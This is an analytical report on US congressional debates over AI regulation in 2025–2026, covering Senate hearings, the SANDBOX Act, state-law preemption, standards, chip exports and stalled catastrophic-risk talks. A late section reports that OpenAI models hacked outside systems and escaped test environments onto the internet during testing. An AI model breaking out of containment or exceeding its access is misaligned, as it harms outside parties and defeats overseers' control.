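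In May 2025 Cruz asked Altman how harmful a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would be. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman said. He no longer proposed a licensing agency, and he now wanted industry to work out standards before a government body adopted them. When John Hickenlooper asked about voluntary evaluations, Altman still called outside testers a critical part of OpenAI's process.

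Altman moved only part of the way toward Cruz's position. When Schatz asked whether self-regulation was sufficient, he said no, and he agreed with Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. He explained the change by saying that he had learned more about how the world works and was "more afraid that it could go too far".

The two answers conflict only in part. Cruz described a heavy general process, while the license Altman suggested in 2023 would have covered only powerful models, and he said then that he did not want to slow down small companies. But a license is a form of prior approval, and in 2025 Altman did not suggest one for any model. Commercial interest could explain either position, since a license can keep rivals out of a market and a light framework lets the leading company release products faster.

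### Kratsios before the subcommittee, 10 September 2025

Ted Budd's subcommittee questioned Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, about the AI Action Plan the White House had published in July. The plan covers innovation, infrastructure and international partnerships. Kratsios asked Congress for "regulatory clarity and certainty", faster permits and help selling American chips, models and applications abroad as a package, according to the committee's transcript.

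Kratsios argued against a single AI law because he thought it would lead the country down Europe's path. He said that a medical diagnostic tool and a driverless car need different rules, and that the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Transportation already know their fields. When Hickenlooper asked about independent evaluation of models, Kratsios said that the science was "certainly not advanced enough" and that NIST should first work out how to measure them. This is a serious problem for any law that requires models to pass a test before release.

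Kratsios cited drones as evidence that sandboxes work. A pilot program from President Trump's first term had let companies fly them under relaxed rules, and the data helped regulators write a new rule on flights beyond the operator's sight. He spoke of the rule as finished, but the Federal Aviation Administration had only proposed it that August, almost eight years after the program began. The example supports his claim that sandboxes produce useful data, but it doesn't show that they produce new rules quickly.

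Democrats mostly asked about the administration's record. Tammy Baldwin objected to canceled science grants, and Ed Markey cited an estimate that data centers would raise electricity bills by as much as 25 percent over four years. Jacky Rosen and Gary Peters asked why agencies were buying Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after it had produced antisemitic content. Kratsios replied that an executive order required models bought by the government to be "truth seeking and accurate". Markey called that order extortion, because a company could lose contracts over political content in its chatbot's answers. The administration was using its purchasing power to influence models' output, which is at odds with light regulation.

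### Cruz's framework and the SANDBOX Act

Cruz released a framework on the day of the September hearing. Its five parts, as set out in Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework*, are:

- innovation and growth, through a sandbox, faster permits and access to federal data for training models
- free speech, by stopping government censorship at home and abroad and changing NIST's goals for AI
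- a single set of rules, with federal standards that would probably override state laws, after an attempt to halt those laws had failed that summer
- protection from harmful uses, especially impersonation scams and sexual images of children
- human dignity, including more attention to bioethics and opposition to AI-driven eugenics

Only the sandbox came with the text of a bill. Under the U.S. Senate's *SANDBOX Act* (2025), the process would run as follows:

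1. A company that develops or uses AI applies to OSTP. It names each federal rule it wants waived or changed and describes the benefits, the foreseeable risks and how it would reduce them. It must have a business in the United States or plan to set one up. The OSTP director can also propose waivers for other companies to use.
2. OSTP has 14 days to send the application to the agency that enforces the rule. The agency then has 90 days to decide and can ask for 30 more. If it misses the deadline, OSTP presumes that it does not object.
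3. If the agency refuses, the company can appeal to the OSTP director, who has 60 days to respond and can overrule the agency.
4. The company signs an agreement on limiting the risks. It must tell consumers about the waiver and report any harm within 72 hours.
5. The waiver lasts two years, with up to four renewals, for a total of ten years. The director must renew it unless circumstances have materially changed or the company has broken the agreement and cannot put that right.
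6. OSTP reports to Congress each year on the waivers and any benefits or harm. It also recommends rules to repeal or amend, which Congress can do by simple majority, without a filibuster in the Senate.

A waiver can cover almost any agency regulation or guidance, including rules that Congress ordered the agency to write, but not a statute or a state law. Consumers keep their rights to sue for actual damages.

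Suppose a bank has an AI model that predicts well who will repay a loan but whose refusals are hard to explain. Lenders must give rejected applicants reasons, and Kraus reports that the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants this requirement relaxed. The bank asks OSTP to waive that part of Regulation B, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's fair-lending rule. The bureau takes its full 90 days and refuses, and the bank appeals the same day. OSTP must answer by day 164. If OSTP grants the appeal, the written agreement could take up to 45 more days, so the waiver could begin about seven months after the application. It could last until the bank had used the model for ten years.

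The bureau would have trouble defending its refusal. The bill limits "economic damage" to "tangible, physical harm" to a consumer's property or assets, which does not cover an unexplained denial of credit. The bureau would probably have to argue that withholding the reasons was unfair or deceptive. But the bank might gain less than it hoped. A statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, separately entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons, so the bank's lawyers could well advise it to keep sending them.

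### Objections to the sandbox

J.B. Branch of the consumer group Public Citizen told Roll Call that companies with unsafe products "could get hall passes" from rules meant to protect the public. The National Consumer Law Center joined a letter against the bill. Its summary, *Letter Opposing S.2750*, describes waivers of "federal law" for up to a decade. That description is too broad, since statutes stay in force. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat whose state has its own AI sandbox, doubted at the September hearing that OSTP was the right place for a federal one, "if we need one at all".

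Cruz replied that a sandbox "is not a free pass" and that participants must follow the same laws as everyone else. He is right that participants could still be sued and would still be subject to most criminal law. But a participant would not have to follow the waived rule, and no agency could fine it for breaking that rule as long as it kept to its agreement. The right to sue is a weak substitute for agency enforcement when each customer loses little or never learns what went wrong.

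The White House's power over agencies is harder to defend. At the hearing, Cantwell asked Kratsios whether an AI "czar" would be approving and rejecting requests every day. "No, no, that sits with the agencies," he said. But the bill Cruz introduced that day gives Kratsios's office the final decision.

The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Unveils AI Policy Framework to Strengthen American AI Leadership* lists the Chamber of Commerce and the Information Technology Industry Council among the supporters, and notes that more than fifty countries have used sandboxes for financial services. Even the European Union's AI Act requires member states to set them up. These precedents support trying new products under supervision. They offer less support for the appeal to the White House, because in Britain's financial sandbox, the model for many others, the regulator itself decides.

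In June 2026, nine months after its introduction, the bill had no cosponsors and Congress had taken no action on it, according to *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* (2025), a page of the American Institute of Physics' bill tracker.

### Two hearings on uses of AI in 2026

Budd's subcommittee turned from AI rules to AI products at its hearing on 3 March 2026, "Less Hype, More Help". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* (2026) said he wanted "real-world AI success stories". Three of the four witnesses worked for companies that sell AI or robots: Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists; Brittany Ng of Siemens's industrial software arm; and Damion Shelton of Agility Robotics, which builds humanoid robots. The fourth, Mark Muro, came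 from the Brookings Institution. The panel was better placed to describe benefits than failures. Cruz acknowledged in the announcement that AI's growth was "not entirely without risks" and mentioned workers and children.

Deb Fischer of Nebraska led the 30 July hearing on communications networks. According to the committee's notice (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026), it would cover how AI could make networks more reliable and secure, and how Washington could help by removing "burdensome regulations" that discourage investment. The witnesses included Jonathan Spalter, for broadband companies; Bob Everson, for the equipment maker Cisco; Dan Watermeier, a Nebraska utility regulator; and Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University. Light regulation here mainly meant removing rules on building and running networks, rather than exempting AI developers from audits.

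### Rules for named harms

Cruz supports new laws where a harm is specific and existing law does not deal with it. His main example is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which he wrote with Klobuchar to deal with real and fake intimate images. Platforms have 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request from the victim. The Senate passed the act by unanimous consent in February 2025, and the House passed it 409 to 2 in April. President Trump signed it on 19 May, and platforms had a year to set up a removal process.

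The act deals with distribution. Altman had told Klobuchar that he did not believe anyone could stop people from generating deepfakes, because freely available models can make them, but that he thought more limits on mass distribution were possible.

Children's safety produced more bills. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Kids Safety Markup* (2026) listed five on the agenda for 5 August 2026. Four passed by voice vote, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*.

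| Bill | Sponsors | Main aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHATBOT Act | Cruz (R), Schatz (D) | Parental controls and privacy protection for minors who use chatbots | Approved |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Markey (D) | Limits on manipulative chatbot design; no advertising to minors through chatbots | Approved |
| Children's Artificial Intelligence Toy Safety Act | Tammy Duckworth (D), Lisa Murkowski (R) | Safety of toys that contain AI | Approved |
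| Kids Online Safety Act | Marsha Blackburn (R), Richard Blumenthal (D) | A duty of care for online platforms | Approved |
| SCREEN Act | Mike Lee (R) | Age checks on pornography sites | 15–13 vote, but no quorum |

Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that the fifth bill failed on a technicality. Senators can vote by proxy, but a majority of the committee must be in the room to send a bill to the full Senate.

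*Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*, from Cruz's side of the Senate Commerce Committee, says the act advanced "with unanimous support". Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids’ Online Safety Bills* says nobody recorded an objection, which is a safer description because a voice vote leaves no count. Members still agreed much more easily on children's online safety than on catastrophic risks, where talks stalled that year.

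The bills drew complaints from both privacy advocates and industry. The privacy group EPIC welcomed Markey's bill in *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) but regretted that senators had removed individuals' right to sue under it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, objected in *Senate Commerce Committee to Markup Several Bills Aimed at Online Safety* (2026) that "prescriptive federal mandates" would replace parents' judgment. Cruz and Schatz say their bill puts parents in charge.

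Of the four approved bills, the Kids Online Safety Act fits least well with light regulation. Its duty of care would require online platforms to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, the sort of general obligation Cruz does not want for AI developers. He still put the bill, which is meant to protect children, on the agenda. The Senate passed an earlier version 91 to 3 in 2024, but it stalled in the House. In 2026 the House passed its own version, which Blackburn called "toothless" at the markup. Any of the four bills not enacted by the time this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire.

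## Where the two sides part, and the evidence

In August 2026 the two parties agreed fairly easily on protecting children from chatbots, but they have had much more trouble agreeing on rules for the companies that build the models. They differ on whether Congress should override state AI laws, how much force technical standards should have, whether regulation would help China catch up, and whether developers' safety duties should be binding.

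### State laws

Cruz wants preemption, meaning a federal law that overrides state AI laws, because he thinks a patchwork of state rules holds companies back. Cantwell opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). In principle, both could accept a strong federal law that replaced the state ones.

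In 2025 Cruz tried to stop the state laws first. That May the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing them as part of President Trump's tax and spending bill. The Senate took up the bill under budget reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real effect on the budget. A plain ban on state laws would probably have failed that test, so Cruz's June draft made a ten-year pause on a state's AI laws a condition of receiving funds from BEAD, a $42.45 billion federal broadband program. He later said the condition would cover only $500 million in new money. Cantwell argued that the wording still put the original funds at risk.

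Marsha Blackburn's home state, Tennessee, had a law against AI copies of musicians' voices. She negotiated a compromise with Cruz that cut the pause to five years and exempted laws on children's safety and on people's names and likenesses, as long as those laws put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. She dropped the deal a day later and joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 early on 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

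The margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to delete the provision after the compromise collapsed, but he kept calling for a single national rulebook. The vote is better evidence that senators would not suspend state laws without a federal law to replace them. Republicans tried again that autumn to pass preemption through the annual defense bill and failed. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states with laws it considered onerous. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so supporters of preemption still needed Congress.

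The main House proposal of 2026, written by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. In return, large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, including whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk". Roll Call reports that the preemption made the bill unpopular with some safety advocates and some Democrats.

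Neither side has offered good figures on what the patchwork of state laws costs. Duball notes that states have concentrated on narrower subjects, mainly chatbots and automated decisions. A company can usually meet two states' different disclosure requirements, at some expense, but it cannot comply with rules that contradict each other. A count of these contradictions, along with what companies spend on compliance, would be more useful than a count of state bills. The number of state laws is likely to grow, because in November 2026 Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments.

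### Standards

At the May 2025 hearing, Cantwell asked the four executives to answer yes or no on whether the country needed NIST to help develop standards. Lisa Su, Michael Intrator and Brad Smith said yes. Sam Altman replied, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful," according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025).

Smith then corrected the premise, saying that other bodies often draft standards before they go to NIST for adoption. Cantwell accepted this and gave the engineers' association IEEE as an example. Intrator said that standards give everyone a common vocabulary, which speeds up work at home and abroad. Cantwell compared them to HTTP and TCP/IP, the shared rules that let computers exchange web pages and data.

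Her comparison works for standards that help products connect. Companies adopted the internet's protocols without being legally required to because a product that could not connect was worthless. They have less reason to follow a safety standard voluntarily, since a developer that ignores it may get to market sooner. The history of the internet supports Cantwell's case for involving NIST, but it is little help in deciding whether safety standards should be compulsory.

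Republicans were interested in standards too. In July 2026, Ted Budd's subcommittee held a hearing on them called "Measuring What Matters." One of the four witnesses, Walter Copan, had run NIST during Trump's first term. The witnesses came from universities and think tanks, and were better suited to discussing research and measurement than penalties for AI companies.

The parties' main disagreement is over what should happen to a developer that ignores NIST's work. Under Cantwell's October 2026 framework, it could not release its model, while Altman wanted industry to work out the standards before any government body adopted them. The case for a pass mark depends on the measurement problem that Michael Kratsios raised in 2025. A pass mark makes sense if different laboratories can run the same test on a model, get the same result and use it to predict how the model behaves after release. Without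 such tests, a pass or fail would mean little, though a law could still require developers to document their work and report incidents.

### China and chip exports

Cruz describes AI as an economic and ideological race with China, and House Speaker Mike Johnson used the same argument in September 2026. Johnson said companies could slow themselves down if they wished, but with a moratorium on development "we will lose our edge to China". But his fellow Republican John Thune, now the Senate majority leader, told reporters that Congress could deal with the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead". Cantwell also calls AI a race, and argues that American standards would help to win it.

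There was much less disagreement about exports in May 2025. Cantwell wanted "very broad distribution" of American chips and technology to partners that follow American rules, as quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *At Hearing with Industry Leaders, Cantwell Seeks to Accelerate U.S. Leadership*. She gave Malaysia as an example of a country that could buy chips if it certified, under monitoring, that none went on to China. She also proposed a "Tech NATO", in which five advanced democracies would tell the world which suppliers to trust. Intrator agreed with the aim but doubted that it would work outside the group, where he said countries would still want AI and would buy whatever they could get, even if it was worse. Su thought the United States could supply its allies, "in the very broadest sense", while keeping suitable controls.

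The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a gap of between four and fourteen months. American developers kept that lead without having to get approval for their models, so the estimate cannot show how much an approval rule would have reduced it.

Since January, large developers have also been subject to California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which requires them to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law has not visibly slowed OpenAI or Anthropic, both based in San Francisco. In September they were still the American companies best known for advanced models, and OpenAI announced a long list of new products that month. But the law does not let California hold back a model, so this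 is evidence about the effects of requiring disclosure, not of requiring approval.

The third piece of evidence is chip export licenses. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports from licensing records that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China. The licenses show which sales officials were willing to allow, but not whether sales protect the American lead. They also concern China, whereas Cantwell was talking about partner countries, and they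 have no bearing on rules for releasing models.

China offers a closer test of approval requirements. Since 2023, its regulators have required companies to pass a security assessment and register many chatbots before offering them to the public, yet Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier. The effect of the Chinese process is hard to isolate because it is largely about political content and the developers face other obstacles, such as limited access to chips.

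The best evidence would come from comparing similar models that did and did not have to pass a safety check, and measuring the delay. One bill from September 2026 would give the government access to a model 45 days before release. Those 45 days would use up about a fifth of a seven-month lead if they were added to the company's own testing, but the delay could be close to zero if the two ran at the same time. The company could also keep developing its next model in the meantime.

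### Binding or voluntary safety duties

Cruz, Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar negotiated a bill on catastrophic risks in 2026. It built on Thune and Klobuchar's accountability bill, which the committee approved in 2024. The talks became more urgent in September, when leaders of some of the largest AI companies called for slower development and an Anthropic researcher resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by 2030.

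Rozen (2026) drew on conversations with a Senate aide and lobbyists to describe the draft in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*. The draft would put a duty of care on developers, as the Kids Online Safety Act would on platforms. The commerce secretary could demand proof that a company was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test its products. The negotiators were also debating whether to let the government block a model it considered unsafe, a decision the company could challenge in federal court. The draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks from AI models.

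The draft went well beyond the light-touch regulation Cruz had argued for in 2025, though it dealt only with the most serious risks. Its effect would depend on how "reasonable" was defined, and Rozen could not find a definition. If the law left the definition to the commerce secretary, a company might need something close to a license under one administration and face very few requirements under the next.

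Cantwell had given feedback but was not in the negotiations. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reports that she posted her concerns on the social network X on 9 September. By 29 September the talks had stalled. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), Cruz said that there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and that he was "frustrated by that". Any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress.

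That same day, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the full Senate to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Cruz objected. Hours later, the White House released a voluntary agreement with AI companies.

| Plan | What developers would do | Who would check | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's draft | Take reasonable steps to prevent harm and prove it on request | Commerce secretary and government auditors | Talks stalled by 29 September 2026 |
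| Warner's bill | Adopt safety plans; give access to new models at least 45 days before release; report incidents within 30 days, or 72 hours if they pose an imminent threat to national security | An AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with power to set enforceable standards | Cruz objected on 29 September |
| White House accord | Monitor models' abilities and behavior; have an internal team check those controls; give a board committee oversight | An independent outside auditor or evaluator | Six companies signed on 29 September |

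Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports Cruz's reasons. He thought the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that a federal standard must deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

His complaint about haste was fair, because the bill did not yet have a number and unanimous consent would have allowed no amendments. His point about judges is also serious, because a court can protect a company from an official who misuses the power to block its product. But judges would need technical evidence about the model, collected before the release date. Warner's 45 days of access would allow for that, so one law could include both ideas.

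Brian Schatz, a cosponsor, argued for compulsory rules by asking whether firms heading for some of the largest stock market listings in history would put safety ahead of their share price. The split was not strictly partisan. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, cited national security the same day in calling for mandatory testing before release.

The accord signed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia reflects Trump's statement that companies should police themselves. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control: the company's own monitoring, a separate internal team, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no legal requirements, and the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The signers said it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps". Anthropic's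 Dario Amodei called the pact only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said the companies were already "accepting responsibility".

The government had another voluntary arrangement for reviewing frontier models, under an executive order of 2 June. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that officials would not publish its terms. In September a group of AI policy advocates asked Trump to release them (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy weakens the case for voluntary oversight, because outsiders cannot tell what the companies have agreed to or whether they have done it.

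Events in 2026 gave both sides evidence. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, recounts a New York Times report from the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. This is strong evidence against relying on a company's own controls. But Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", so a company can sometimes hold back without a legal order.

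The hacking incidents support a check just before release less than they first appear to. Several happened while companies were testing their models, which got out of the test environment and onto the internet. A board that received a model 45 days before release might have been too late to prevent them. Warner's requirements for safety plans and incident reports fit these cases better.

The accord's first real test will come when an outside auditor finds a serious fault in a model that a company wants to release. If the company fixes the fault and the auditor publishes the finding, the voluntary approach will look much stronger. The equivalent evidence for compulsory review would be dangerous faults that the company missed and government testers found, along with a record of the delays the review caused.

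The committee scheduled a markup for 18 November, in the lame-duck session Cruz had mentioned, but it does not appear to have approved a catastrophic-risk bill. Committee member John Hickenlooper complained in a letter the next day that the Senate was "acting too slowly" on AI, and he did not mention such a bill.

### The new majority

In November 2026, Democrats won 56 of the Senate's 100 seats and at least 259 of the House's 435. They take control of both chambers on 3 January 2027. By custom the ranking member becomes chairman when the majority changes, so Cantwell, who chaired the committee from 2021 until January 2025, will probably succeed Cruz. The committee's Democratic majority could then approve bills and subpoenas. Ed Markey, another Democrat on the committee, joked on election night that somebody would have to "plant new forests" for all the subpoenas.

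Passing a law will be much harder. Democrats would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster. Trump opposes mandatory rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone voted, including at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, suggested in Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) that Democrats could add AI rules to the routine bills Congress has to pass every year. He also thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition.

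Some Democrats want a new committee for AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called for a bipartisan select committee in September (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Ruben Gallego of Arizona also asked for one that would hold hearings on national security and study jobs, children, elections and energy (Office of Senator Gallego, *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*).

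Hickenlooper (2026) took up the idea in his 19 November letter to the two candidates for majority leader, Chuck Schumer of New York and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. He wrote that a select committee could "complement the work of our other relevant committees". He also asked for outside evaluation of models and suggested that Congress consider banning recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable without human control. *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026) reports that Van Hollen answered with a plan for a joint committee of both chambers and mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies.

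The Senate would have to pass a resolution to create a select committee, and would decide in that resolution whether the committee could write bills or only investigate. If it could write bills, it could take over much of the Commerce Committee's work on AI. Some incoming House committee leaders were already lobbying against a select committee in their own chamber to protect their jurisdictions. Senate Democrats re-elected Schumer as their leader on 1 December, and he had not said whether he supported a joint committee.
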